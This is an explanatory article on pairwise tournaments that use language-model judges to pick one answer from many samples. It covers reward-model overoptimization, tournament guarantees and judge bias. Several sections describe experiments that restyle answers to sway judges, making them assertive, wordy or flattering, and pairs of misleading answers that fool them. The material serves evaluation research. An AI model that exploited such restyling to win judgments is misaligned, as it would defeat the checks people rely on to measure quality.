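# Judge biases in pairwise tournaments that select one answer from many samples

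## Choosing one answer from many by comparing them in pairs

A pairwise tournament picks one answer from many that a language model has written to the same question. A judge, usually another language model or the same one under a different prompt, reads two answers together and names the better one. Depending on the format, winners face other winners or every answer accumulates wins and losses, and the system returns the top answer. The method is attractive for questions that no program can grade because it needs no answer key or specially trained scoring model.

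### Why systems sample many answers

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so asking it the same question twenty times can yield twenty different answers, some right and some wrong. The N answers sampled for one question form the *candidate pool*. The chance that at least one of them is correct is *pass@N*, and no method that returns an answer from the pool can have higher accuracy than that. The accuracy of a single try is *pass@1*.

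Even the strongest models do much better with several tries than with one. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) compares pass@1 with pass@5 on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 13.0 points higher with five tries, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 20.9 points higher. Weaker models can also improve a lot with enough tries. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct found a correct solution to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems within 100 samples, and to 98.44% within 10,000.

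If each try succeeds independently with probability s, then pass@N, the chance that at least one of N tries is correct, is 1 − (1 − s)^N. A model that is right 20% of the time would have an 83% chance of at least one correct answer in eight tries. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this formula overestimates pass@N across a whole benchmark, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the model has no chance on half the problems and solves each of the others 40% of the time. Its average success rate is still 20%, but pass@8 drops to 49% because extra tries only help on the problems it can solve.

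A correct answer in the pool is useful only if the system can find it. Sometimes a program can do this by running code against tests or checking a formal proof. Bay and Yearick call a perfect and general checker "the rare exception", and note that a wrong answer can pass a finite set of tests. The simplest substitute is majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. It suits questions whose answer is a number or a letter, but not essays or whole programs, and when the most common answer is wrong, more samples make that answer more likely to win. In *Large Language Monkeys*, common selection methods stopped improving after about 100 samples on tasks without an automatic checker. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) states formally that more samples make a useful answer more likely to appear but give the selector no new information for recognizing it.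 That information has to come from another source, such as a test, a proof checker or a reviewer with relevant knowledge.

How often a tournament passes over a correct answer varies widely. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) ran tournaments on pools of 16 answers and separated questions with no correct answer in the pool from those where the tournament missed one. On problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, GPT-5.2 produced no correct answer 57.0% of the time, and the tournament missed an available one only 1.1% of the time. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the same model's pool held a correct answer for about 28% of the questions, and the tournament missed it on nearly half of those. Some of the missed answers were probably lucky guesses with poor reasoning behind them,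 but the tournament still missed far more correct answers on these questions than on the mathematics problems.

### Best-of-n and overoptimization

The older approach scores each answer separately. A *scalar reward model* is a language model with an added output that returns a single number for an answer. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers for which people have marked a preference, and they use its number as a stand-in for quality. *Best-of-n* means sampling n answers and returning the one that the selector scores highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens as n becomes large. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels to do the selecting. As n grew, the gold score of the selected answer first rose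 and then fell, following the curve d(α − βd). Here d measures how far selection has moved the output away from what the model ordinarily writes, and it grows roughly with the square root of log n. The values of α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. This rise and fall is an example of *overoptimization*, which means selecting so hard on a stand-in for quality that its score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the problem with newer models and up to 8,192 answers per question. The best quality they could reach grew only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data.

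### A knockout among eight answers

One contest problem in Guan and Du is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations counted as different. The correct answer is 56. Suppose a model writes eight solutions, and three of them reach 56. In a *knockout tournament*, the eight solutions are paired at random, and the judge picks a winner from each pair. The four winners are paired for two more matches, and the winners of those meet in a final. Each match removes one answer, so the tournament takes seven matches, played over three rounds. In general, n answers need n − 1 matches and about log₂ n rounds (*Reward Reasoning Model*, 2025). When the number of answers is odd, one of them advances without playing, as in the exam-grading tournaments in *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025).

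In one match on this problem, the judge compares a solution whose answer is 8 with one whose answer is 56. Both solutions list the same forbidden neighbours, state that 7 can stand only between 1 and 2, and give four possible orders for the remaining numbers. The wrong solution then fixes 7 in a single place, while the correct one includes all seven places where it could stand. The wrong solution looks complete when read alone, but comparing the two shows that they differ only by this factor of seven. Guan and Du decide each match by a vote across five differently worded prompts, and four of the five votes here went to 56.

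The format takes little compute, but one wrong judgment can eliminate a correct solution. If the pool held only one correct solution, it would have to win three matches in a row. Suppose the judge picks the correct side in 85% of matches between a right and a wrong answer, which is close to what Guan and Du measured on these contest problems. The correct solution would then win all three matches with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, assuming independent errors. Several correct solutions improve the odds, because a match between two of them always advances a correct one.

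A *round-robin* compares every answer with every other and selects the one with the best record. Eight answers need 28 comparisons, and this number grows with the square of the number of answers, so systems with more answers often compare only a sample of the pairs. They then fit ratings like those used in chess, which give an answer more credit for beating a strong opponent.

*Swiss pairing* runs for a fixed number of rounds and eliminates no answers. Each round matches answers with similar records, so strong answers soon meet each other, and the answer with the best record at the end wins. In the version that Guan and Du tested, eight answers play twelve matches over three rounds.

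Which of these formats is used seems to matter less than whether answers are compared at all. Guan and Du had GPT-5.2 complete legal chess moves and selected one of eight attempts at each problem. A knockout was right on 70.0% of problems, Swiss pairing on 70.3%, and a double-elimination bracket, in which an answer leaves only after two losses, on 72.3%. When the same five prompts were used to approve or reject each attempt on its own, accuracy was 62.0%.

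Several current systems select answers by comparing them in pairs. In *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), which is built for hard programming problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 20 solutions and also judges them. In each round, every solution faces four random opponents, and the model uses the judge's criticisms to rewrite all but the weakest quarter. A final round, in which each solution faces ten opponents, settles the ranking. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of Swiss pairing. It first gives every answer a minimum number of matches, then uses the remaining matches on pairs whose scores are close. The judge rates both answers in a match from 1 to 10, and a lopsided result counts for more than a narrow one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a hybrid that takes less compute. The answers first play their neighbours in a random ring, and the best few then serve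 as fixed opponents for all the others.

### What comparison promises, and what it leaves open

These systems all rest on the hope that comparing answers is easier than scoring them. Guan and Du give the example of an optometrist, who asks which of two lenses is clearer rather than asking the patient to name a prescription. Scoring requires a scale on which 8 out of 10 means the same thing for every answer, while comparing only requires deciding which answer is better. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a model rated 16 solutions to a coding problem one at a time and gave 12 of them full marks, though only four were correct. The solution it selected was too slow for large inputs. Their tournament, with the same model as judge, selected a correct one. On 500 pairs of programs, Zhou and colleagues measured 86% accuracy for side-by-side judgments and 59% for separate ones.

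Comparing answers does not always help. Sandan and colleagues found that a knockout brought Llama judges closer to human graders on university exams. On machine translation, however, their largest judge's correlation with human scores fell from 0.40 with separate scoring to 0.27 with a knockout. They suggest that the translation task was simple enough for the large judge to handle without comparisons, and that showing it a second text only added noise.

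The judge has no answer key, so its preference is a proxy for quality, just as a reward model's score is. The reward models of Gao and colleagues also learned from pairwise preferences. A tournament may well capture the judge's preference more accurately, but that does not make it a preference for correct answers.

An experiment by Guan and Du shows that changing the judge's preferences changes which answers win. They added a prompt that voted for the more concise solution and gave its vote triple weight. With the same pools of answers, the winners on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination became on average 13% shorter for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% shorter for GPT-5.2, with little loss of accuracy. A judge that favors long answers without being told to could similarly make the winners longer.

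In a test by Zhou and colleagues on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the accuracy of the tournament winner fell from 58.5% to 54.3% over two rounds of judging and rewriting, while majority voting over the same pools improved by 3.1 points. Accuracy in the humanities and social sciences fell from 75% to 50%, though that category had only eight questions. The rewriting makes it hard to say how much selection itself contributed to the decline. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the selector, which "inherits the judge's biases". If that is right, a tournament may mostly shift the overoptimization seen with reward models to the judge instead of preventing it.

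Whether repeating a comparison helps depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Suppose one person at a baking contest tastes two cakes and picks the better one. The taster's verdict on the same two cakes may change from day to day because of tiredness or a recent coffee. This variation is *judge noise*, and repeated tastings average it out. But if the taster also has a sweet tooth, the sweeter cake keeps winning, and more tastings only make the result look more certain. An error that the judge repeats in this way is *judge bias*.

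Taking the majority of repeated verdicts helps only if the judge picks the right answer more often than not. If a judge picks the wrong answer of a pair 30% of the time, the majority of five independent verdicts is wrong only 16% of the time. If it picks the wrong one 70% of the time, the majority of five is wrong 84% of the time, and adding more verdicts raises the error rate further. Buvanesh and colleagues distinguish noise from bias by ranking the same pool 20 times. Pairs whose order flips between rankings indicate noise, while pairs that repeatedly come out in the wrong order indicate bias.

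Five biases can decide a match. The judge may favor an answer because it appears in a certain position in the prompt, is longer, sounds confident, is written in the judge's own style, or gives reasoning that is convincing but wrong.

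## Why more rounds remove random errors but not a judge's consistent ones

A tournament can make up for a judge that is often wrong, as long as its mistakes are random. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves this for knockouts and round-robins, and states what the judge must be able to do in each.

### The knockout guarantee

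In their knockout, the judge compares the two answers in each match K times, and the answer with more votes advances. The probability that the tournament returns a wrong answer is at most

(1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · exp(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²)

N is the number of answers in the pool, and p_gen is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. A pair is mixed if it contains one correct and one wrong answer, and p_comp is the chance that a single verdict on a mixed pair picks the correct one. Both probabilities are for one particular question, not averages over a benchmark. The number of rounds is ⌈log₂ N⌉, and exp(z) means e to the power z.

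The part before the plus sign, 1 − pass@N, is the chance that the pool holds no correct answer. The rest covers the judge's mistakes, and the proof follows one correct answer through the bracket. If it meets another correct answer, a correct one advances whatever the verdict, so a match can fail only when it meets a wrong answer and the majority of K verdicts doesn't pick the correct one. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value, the chance of failure in such a match is at most exp(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²). Winning the tournament takes at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ matches, so the proof adds up that many chances of failure.

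Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge picks the correct answer 80% of the time whenever it compares a correct answer with an incorrect one (p_comp = 0.8). With 16 answers and 29 verdicts per match, or 435 verdicts in total, the chance of failure is at most 2.5%. Keeping the same bound with 1,024 answers takes only about 18% more verdicts per match. The judge's accuracy matters much more, because the number of verdicts needed grows with 1/(p_comp − 0.5)². A judge that is right 55% of the time needs 36 times as many verdicts as one that is right 80% of the time.

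Chen and colleagues also show that enlarging the pool is enough to overcome random errors, even with one verdict per match. Let p be the share of correct answers among those still in the tournament, and q the chance that a correct answer beats a wrong one. Two random survivors are both correct with probability p², and form a mixed pair with probability 2p(1 − p). After the next round the share of correct answers is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p)q, which is larger than p whenever q is above one half. Starting from 30% with q = 0.8, the share rises to 43%, 57%, 72%, 84%, 92% and 96% over six rounds, which require a pool of 64. The chance of failure shrinks as a power of the pool size.

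### The condition on every pair

Both results require the judge to beat chance on every mixed pair that the model could produce, so a good average is not enough. Suppose a judge picks the correct side of mixed pairs 80% of the time on average. If it is right 80% of the time on each pair, a majority of five verdicts is right 94% of the time. But if it is always right on four pairs out of five and always wrong on the fifth, a majority vote is still right only 80% of the time, no matter how many verdicts it uses.

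Real judges' errors are partly random and partly consistent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between errors in repeated votes from one model and used it to predict how accurate a jury of such votes would be. The predictions came within 0.02 of the observed accuracy and were better than predictions that treated the votes as independent. The paper concludes that majority voting is "not a generic reliability amplifier" for these judges. Guan and Du similarly argue that Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the classic argument for majority votes, assumes independent voters, which does not hold well for language models that share errors.

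Chen and colleagues call the condition on every pair "somewhat restricted and non-robust", and it failed on some questions in their experiments. They ran knockouts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, using two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, together. Accuracy rose from 45% for a single answer to 55% with 64 answers. They then estimated p_comp for each question and kept the questions where the estimate was above 0.5 and the pool contained both correct and wrong answers. In new tournaments on those questions, accuracy rose from 55% to 80% before levelling off. It came closer to 100% when they kept only questions with an estimate above 0.6 or 0.7. So the theory describes the questions that meet its condition fairly well, but a benchmark also contains questions that don't meet it.

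In the same experiments, adding more verdicts per match made almost no difference once a single model had judged each pair in both orders. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to their judge's low sampling temperature, which left little noise to average out. They also suggest that the subject matters. The judge can compare two chains of reasoning on an engineering problem and look for the mistake, but p_comp may be close to one half or below it on a philosophy question that depends on a fact the model does not know.

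### A pool with convincing wrong answers

The effect of a few pairs that the judge gets consistently wrong is easiest to see in a small calculation. Divide the answers into types. Let x_i be the share of type i among the answers still in a knockout, and p_ij the chance that an answer of type i beats one of type j. After the next round the share of type i is

x_i′ = x_i (x_i + 2 Σ x_j p_ij)

where the sum runs over all the other types j. Two answers of type i meet with probability x_i², and then type i advances for certain. An answer of type i meets one of type j with probability 2x_i x_j, and wins that match with probability p_ij.

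Suppose 30% of the answers are correct, 60% are plainly wrong, and 10% are wrong but convincing. The judge picks a correct answer over a plainly wrong one 80% of the time, and a convincing answer over a plainly wrong one also 80% of the time. Between a convincing wrong answer and a correct one, however, it picks the wrong one 65% of the time. After one round the share of correct answers is 0.3 × (0.3 + 2 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.35)), or 39.9%. Repeating the step gives the chance of a correct winner for larger pools:

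| Answers in the pool | At least one is correct | Correct winner, one verdict per match | Correct winner, majority of five | Correct winner, unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 40% | 44% | 45% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% | 56% | 53% |
| 8 | 94% | 55% | 56% | 41% |
| 16 | over 99% | 57% | 47% | 19% |
| 32 | over 99% | 54% | 35% | 3% |
| 64 | over 99% | 48% | 23% | 0.1% |

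With one verdict per match, the early rounds remove most of the plainly wrong answers, as theory predicts. Their share drops from 60% at the start to 9% after four rounds. But this also helps the convincing wrong answers, whose share grows from 10% to 34%. From then on, a correct answer mostly meets opponents that beat it. In a pool of 512 answers, the chance of a correct winner is 28%, which is worse than returning one answer at random.

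A test of this judge on random pairs would give little warning of its poor accuracy in the final. It picks the correct answer in 74% of mixed pairs from the original pool, but in only 39% of mixed pairs in the final of a 64-answer knockout. Its accuracy falls because the earlier rounds have removed most of the pairs on which it does well.

Taking more verdicts per match improves results in the small pools but worsens them in the large ones. A majority of five raises the judge's accuracy against plainly wrong answers from 80% to 94%, which helps the small pools, but it also raises a convincing wrong answer's chance of beating a correct one from 65% to about 76%. Buvanesh and colleagues split the chance p of misordering a pair into squared bias, p², and variance, p(1 − p). For a convincing wrong answer against a correct one, five verdicts lower the variance from 0.23 to 0.18 but raise the squared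 bias from 0.42 to 0.58. With unlimited verdicts, match results are no longer random, and a convincing wrong answer wins whenever the pool contains one. The correct answers in the one-verdict column win partly because the judge's verdicts are inconsistent.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the pool size at which accuracy peaks depends on them. If only 1% of the answers were convincing and 69% plainly wrong, the chance of a correct winner would reach 89% at 64 answers and begin to fall only in larger pools. If the judge favored the correct answer even slightly over the convincing one, the guarantee would apply and the chance would keep rising toward 100%.

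Experiments with real judges also show that stable verdicts can be wrong. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, showed 29 pairs of answers 50 times each to two older judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. On average, 11 verdicts were enough for their majority to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. Because this test compares a judge only with itself, it measures how many verdicts are needed for a stable result, but not whether that result is right.

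*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared the verdicts of five newer models with users' votes on 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Each model judged 500 of these pairs three times and gave the same verdict every time on between 81% and 100% of them. Users clearly preferred one chatbot in 23 pairings. With up to 100 verdicts per pairing, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed to reproduce the users' preference reliably in one of the 23, Claude Opus 5.5 in eight and GPT-6 Luna in 16.

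In those pairings, the judge either leaned the other way or was too evenly split for 100 verdicts to settle the matter. Han and Kim see this as consistent with the theory that bias rather than noise limits how much extra verdicts can help. Users' votes measure taste rather than correctness, so the study shows that the judge consistently disagrees with people, not necessarily that it is wrong.

### The round-robin guarantee

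A round-robin gives an answer that loses one match a chance to recover, and its guarantee accordingly tolerates some consistent mistakes. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyze, each answer meets K randomly chosen opponents from the pool, and the answer with the highest share of wins is the output. The condition concerns an answer's average win rate, meaning its chance of beating a random answer from the same model. Some correct answers must have average win rates that exceed that of every possible wrong answer by at least a margin Δ. If p_cs is the chance of sampling such a strong correct answer, the probability of a wrong output is at most

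(1 − p_cs)^N + 2N·exp(−KΔ²/8) + 2N·exp(−(N − 1)Δ²/8)

The three parts cover a pool with no strong correct answer, win rates measured against too few opponents, and a pool that happens not to represent what the model writes. As long as one correct answer is strong, the others can be weak without doing harm.

The bound is a very loose guide to how many answers and comparisons to use. With a margin of 0.2, the bound on the failure probability falls below 5% only when the pool has about 2,500 answers. In the experiments, which used 16 answers per question, accuracy stopped improving once each answer had faced about four or five opponents.

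In one of the paper's small examples, 20% of the answers are correct, 20% give a wrong answer B and 60% give a wrong answer C. The correct answer beats B only 40% of the time but beats C 90% of the time, while B and C are evenly matched. The average win rates are then 72% for the correct answer, 52% for B and 42% for C, so a large round-robin selects the correct answer even though it usually loses to B. In a knockout with the same numbers and one verdict per match, the chance of a correct winner peaks at 63% with 64 answers and then declines, because B outlasts C and correct answers have to face it in the later rounds.

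The opposite can also happen. If the shares stay the same, but the correct answer beats both B and C 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the correct answer is the favorite in each of its matches. Yet its average win rate is 58%, against 72% for B, because B beats C so often. A large round-robin therefore picks B. The knockout guarantee holds here, but progress is slow. With one verdict per match, a pool of 64 raises the chance of a correct winner from 20% to only 44%. In voting theory, the correct answer is the Condorcet winner because it beats every rival head to head, and B is the Borda winner because it has the best average. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), applies these terms to noisy comparisons.

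Chen and colleagues note that a single wrong answer with an unusually high average win rate breaks their condition, much as best-of-n fails when the search finds a wrong answer that the scorer rates highly. In the example with convincing wrong answers, the average win rates in the original pool are 66.5% for correct answers, 38% for plainly wrong ones and 72.5% for convincing wrong ones. A round-robin over a large pool would therefore choose a convincing wrong answer, just as the knockout does. Chen and colleagues argue that such answers should be rarer in a tournament than under a scoring model, because judges compare answers more reliably than they score them. Their mathematics does not show whether judges are in fact more reliable at comparing.

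*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) considers a tournament that compares every pair of answers once and returns an answer with the most wins. The winner is correct if the pool has at least one correct answer and the judge always prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. The proof is by counting wins. With three correct and five wrong answers, for example, each correct answer beats all five wrong ones, so it has at least five wins. Each wrong answer loses to all three correct ones and can beat only the other four wrong ones, so it has at most four wins. The judge's choices between two correct answers, or between two wrong ones, don't affect whether the winner is correct.

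A large pool contains many pairs, so judging every mixed pair correctly is difficult. Hanneke and colleagues study a judge trained on examples with known correct answers, and their guarantee requires an amount of training data that grows with the square of the pool size. For 16 answers and a 10% overall chance of failure, the argument requires that a random pair be both mixed and misjudged less than about 0.04% of the time. Their theory also assumes that the judge could learn the true standard of correctness, so enough training data can make its errors as rare as desired. The theory doesn't cover a judge with a persistent bias toward long answers.

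### When the judge's choices follow one hidden score

The judge in a tournament never has to give an answer a number, but its choices may still behave as though each answer had one. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard description of paired comparisons, assigns every answer a hidden score θ and sets the chance that answer a beats answer b at

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_a − θ_b)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win, and an answer that leads by 1.39 has an 80% chance of winning. If a judge's choices fit this model, the answer with the highest score is the favorite in every match and also has the highest average win rate. The two examples in which knockouts and round-robins disagree therefore cannot arise.

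A round-robin with enough comparisons then selects the answer with the highest hidden score, and a knockout selects one close to it. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a knockout with repeated comparisons that, with high probability, returns an option that no other option beats by more than a small chosen margin. The method works under regularity conditions that the Bradley–Terry model meets, and the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of options. Both formats therefore approximate best-of-n selection on θ.

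This makes tournaments very similar to scalar reward models. As Hanneke and colleagues describe, the usual way to train a reward model is to assume the Bradley–Terry formula and find the scores that make the recorded preferences most likely. A reward model fitted to a judge's verdicts would estimate the same θ that the tournament maximizes. If the judge's hidden score overrates some feature, stronger selection on that score favors the feature, whether the system computes the score or only compares answers.

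Suppose the hidden score is the sum of an answer's real quality and a bonus for its presentation. If a wrong answer's quality is 1 point lower than a correct one's but its presentation bonus is 1.62 points higher, it leads by 0.62 and wins 65% of their matches. The verdicts depend only on the total scores, so no number of verdicts can show how much of a lead comes from quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) calls quality and presentation "perfectly confounded" in comparison data. Separating them requires an added assumption, and checking that assumption requires some labels from a trusted source.

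The example with convincing wrong answers nearly fits the model. If plainly wrong answers score 0, correct ones 1.39 and convincing wrong ones 2.01, the model reproduces two of the three win rates exactly, but gives 88% instead of 80% for convincing wrong answers against plainly wrong ones. A reward model with these scores would return a convincing wrong answer whenever the pool contained one, as in the table's "unlimited verdicts" column. The one-verdict knockout does much better in large pools, but only because its selection is noisier.

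Common ways of scoring a tournament give each answer a number even when the judge's choices do not fit the model. *Joint Consistency* (2026) lists three: Copeland's method, which counts wins and losses; Elo ratings, which are used in chess; and a fitted Bradley–Terry model. Unlike a reward model's scores, these numbers depend on which other answers are in the pool.

Comparing answers can also have an advantage over scoring each one as correct or wrong. Hanneke and colleagues construct a case in which the possible answers have a known order from better to worse, but the cutoff for an acceptable answer differs from question to question. A yes-or-no scorer trained on other questions cannot determine the cutoff for a new one, and near the cutoff it is wrong about half the time. A judge that compares two answers doesn't need the cutoff, because it only has to pick the better one. A continuous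 score could record the same order, but the paper leaves open whether learning one would work as well.

It is uncertain how well the Bradley–Terry model describes language-model judges. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small, older models rank homeless households by need and emergency patients by urgency. Under the Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced hidden scores, circular preferences (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) should become rarer as the list grows, but their rate stayed about the same. For such judges, the hidden score is an approximation, and different tournament formats may pick different winners. Even a good fit would not rule out bias because, as Pokharel and colleagues note, checks of this kind cannot detect a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict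 itself.

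## Side-by-side comparison against scoring each answer alone

In *pointwise scoring*, the judge scores each answer without seeing the others, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison often pick different winners, though they would mostly agree if the judge applied the same underlying score in both. Experiments with deliberately restyled answers suggest that judges are easier to mislead when they compare answers, but comparison mostly does better in experiments on ordinary samples.

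### Restyling the losing answer

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against comparison. The researchers had OpenAI models rewrite answers in one of three styles. The assertive version used an authoritative tone that left no room for doubt. The wordy version used dense sentences and advanced vocabulary, as if one expert were writing to another. The flattering version was exceptionally polite and encouraging. The models had to change only the tone, keeping all facts and figures and leaving any errors uncorrected.

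Four open models served as judges: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 72B. When comparing, each judge saw the pair in both orders and could choose either answer or a tie. When scoring, it rated one answer at a time from 1 to 7. The researchers calculated the results from the probabilities each judge gave to the possible replies.

The first experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with answers from six older chatbots. The researchers recorded which answer in a pair the judge preferred, restyled the other one and asked the judge again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers side by side, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. All three styles had about the same effect, and the pairwise flip rate stayed between 32% and 38% for all four judges.

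As Tripathi and colleagues point out, this experiment measures how far a judge's preference moves, not whether it is wrong. A low flip rate can also mean that the judge barely distinguishes between answers. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would never flip but would be useless for selection. The expert phrasing may also have made some answers better, and the experiment did not include a neutral rewording for comparison.

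The next two experiments avoid some of these problems because a program could check the answers. Each of 400 prompts combined a question with three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. The judges had to assess only whether an answer followed the rules, so the correct verdict was a tie if both answers followed all three and differed only in style. Separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of these cases, depending on the judge. Comparisons ended in a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the judges could declare one, and the judges tended to favor the restyled answer.

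In the third experiment, the two larger models judged one answer that followed all three rules and another that broke one, two or all three. Without restyling, the judges identified the better answer both when comparing the two and when scoring each alone, especially when the other answer broke several rules. Making the rule-breaking answer more assertive sharply reduced accuracy in comparisons, most of all when it broke only one or two rules. Accuracy hardly changed when the answers were scored separately.

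This result is more informative than the flip rates because one answer was clearly better. It is also hard to attribute to coarse scores, because when the judge scored each answer alone, it gave the broken rule more weight than the tone. Applying the same standard in the comparison would have led to the same verdict, so tone seems to have counted for more when the judge saw the two answers together.

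In a last experiment, Tripathi and colleagues tested how this affects a ranking built from many matches. They made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and recalculated every chatbot's chess-style rating. The three chatbots climbed sharply when the ratings came from side-by-side comparisons, but the changes were smaller when the ratings came from separate scores.

### Misleading answers and a proposed remedy

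Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had already found that whether side-by-side comparison or separate scoring works better depends on the answers. They used 1,131 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but does not. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with human labels. PREPAIR is their proposed remedy.

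| Judge | Misleading pairs: scored alone | Misleading pairs: compared | Misleading pairs: PREPAIR | Ordinary pairs: scored alone | Ordinary pairs: compared | Ordinary pairs: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

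On the misleading pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance when comparing answers. Comparison trailed separate scoring by 16 points for this judge, but by only 2 points for GPT-4o, the strongest of the four. On ordinary pairs, comparison was better for every judge, though part of that advantage may come from how the researchers obtained the separate scores. For the ordinary pairs, they used the scores as the judge wrote them, which makes ties more likely. For the misleading pairs, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which gives finer gradations.

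Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations that a judge had written before choosing the weaker answer in a misleading pair. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with that answer but chose it anyway. They compare this to a job interview in which the more fluent speaker gets an engineering job over a candidate with stronger technical skills. Asking the judge to explain itself before deciding did not reliably help, and it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on misleading pairs from 68% to 63%.

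With PREPAIR, the judge first analyzes each answer without seeing the other. It then receives both answers and both analyses, and picks a winner. To test whether the separation matters, the researchers also had judges write analyses in the same format with both answers in view. GPT-4o-mini scored 69% on the misleading pairs this way, compared with 78% using PREPAIR. For GPT-4o, the separation made no difference.

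The remedy lowered the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini by about three points on ordinary pairs. It would add little compute to a tournament because the judge can reuse each answer's analysis in every match. A round-robin among eight answers would need eight analyses in addition to its 28 comparisons.

### What ties cost

When each answer is scored separately, style often doesn't affect the result because the scores tie. But the system still has to return one answer, and if it picks at random among the tied ones, it loses any information the judge might have provided about them.

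*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this loss. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, on a scale from 0 to 100. Every answer also had a reference label for its quality. *Recovery* is the judge's average gain in quality over a random choice, as a share of the gain from always choosing the best answer. If a random choice has an average quality of 0.70 and the best answer 0.80, a judge whose selections average 0.72 has a recovery of 20%.

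GPT-5's recovery was 21%, and it found the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, where random choice would find it for about 25%. It used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs tied. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels when pooled across all prompts, but 0.27 within a prompt. Much of the pooled correlation came from recognizing which prompts had good answers in general, which doesn't help to choose among four answers to the same prompt.

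Landesberg then had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs in both formats. Comparison reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. On 3,662 of the pairs, the scores tied although the reference labels differed. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs side by side, it almost always picked a winner and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could often distinguish answers that it scored equally. The 7,000 pairs included 500 with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which makes the overall recovery figures somewhat higher than they would be on close pairs alone.

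Averaging several scores is another way to break ties, but it helped much less. On 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score 99% of the time after one round of scoring. Averaging five rounds reduced this to 29%, but selection accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Comparison's advantage on single pairs did not carry over to a small test that more closely resembles a real tournament. Landesberg ran complete round-robins among four answers, with six comparisons per prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, recovery over 100 prompts was 12.3% for comparisons and 26.2% for separate scores. With GPT-5 and 40 prompts, it was 68.6% for comparisons and 79.8% for separate scores, although the comparisons used about twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's recovery from separate scores was only 21% in the main experiment, which makes the two results hard to compare. Still,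 judging single pairs better evidently doesn't guarantee a better final selection.

Ties also explain much of the advantage that Zhou and colleagues found for comparison on pairs of one working and one faulty program. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 86% of pairs when it compared the two programs, but when it judged them separately, it got both right in only 59% of pairs. In the separate judgments, it approved 96% of the working programs and rejected 62% of the faulty ones. These figures imply that it gave both programs the same verdict in about 40% of pairs. If a coin toss decided those ties, separate judgments would pick the working program 79% of the time, and comparison's lead would shrink from 27 points to 7.

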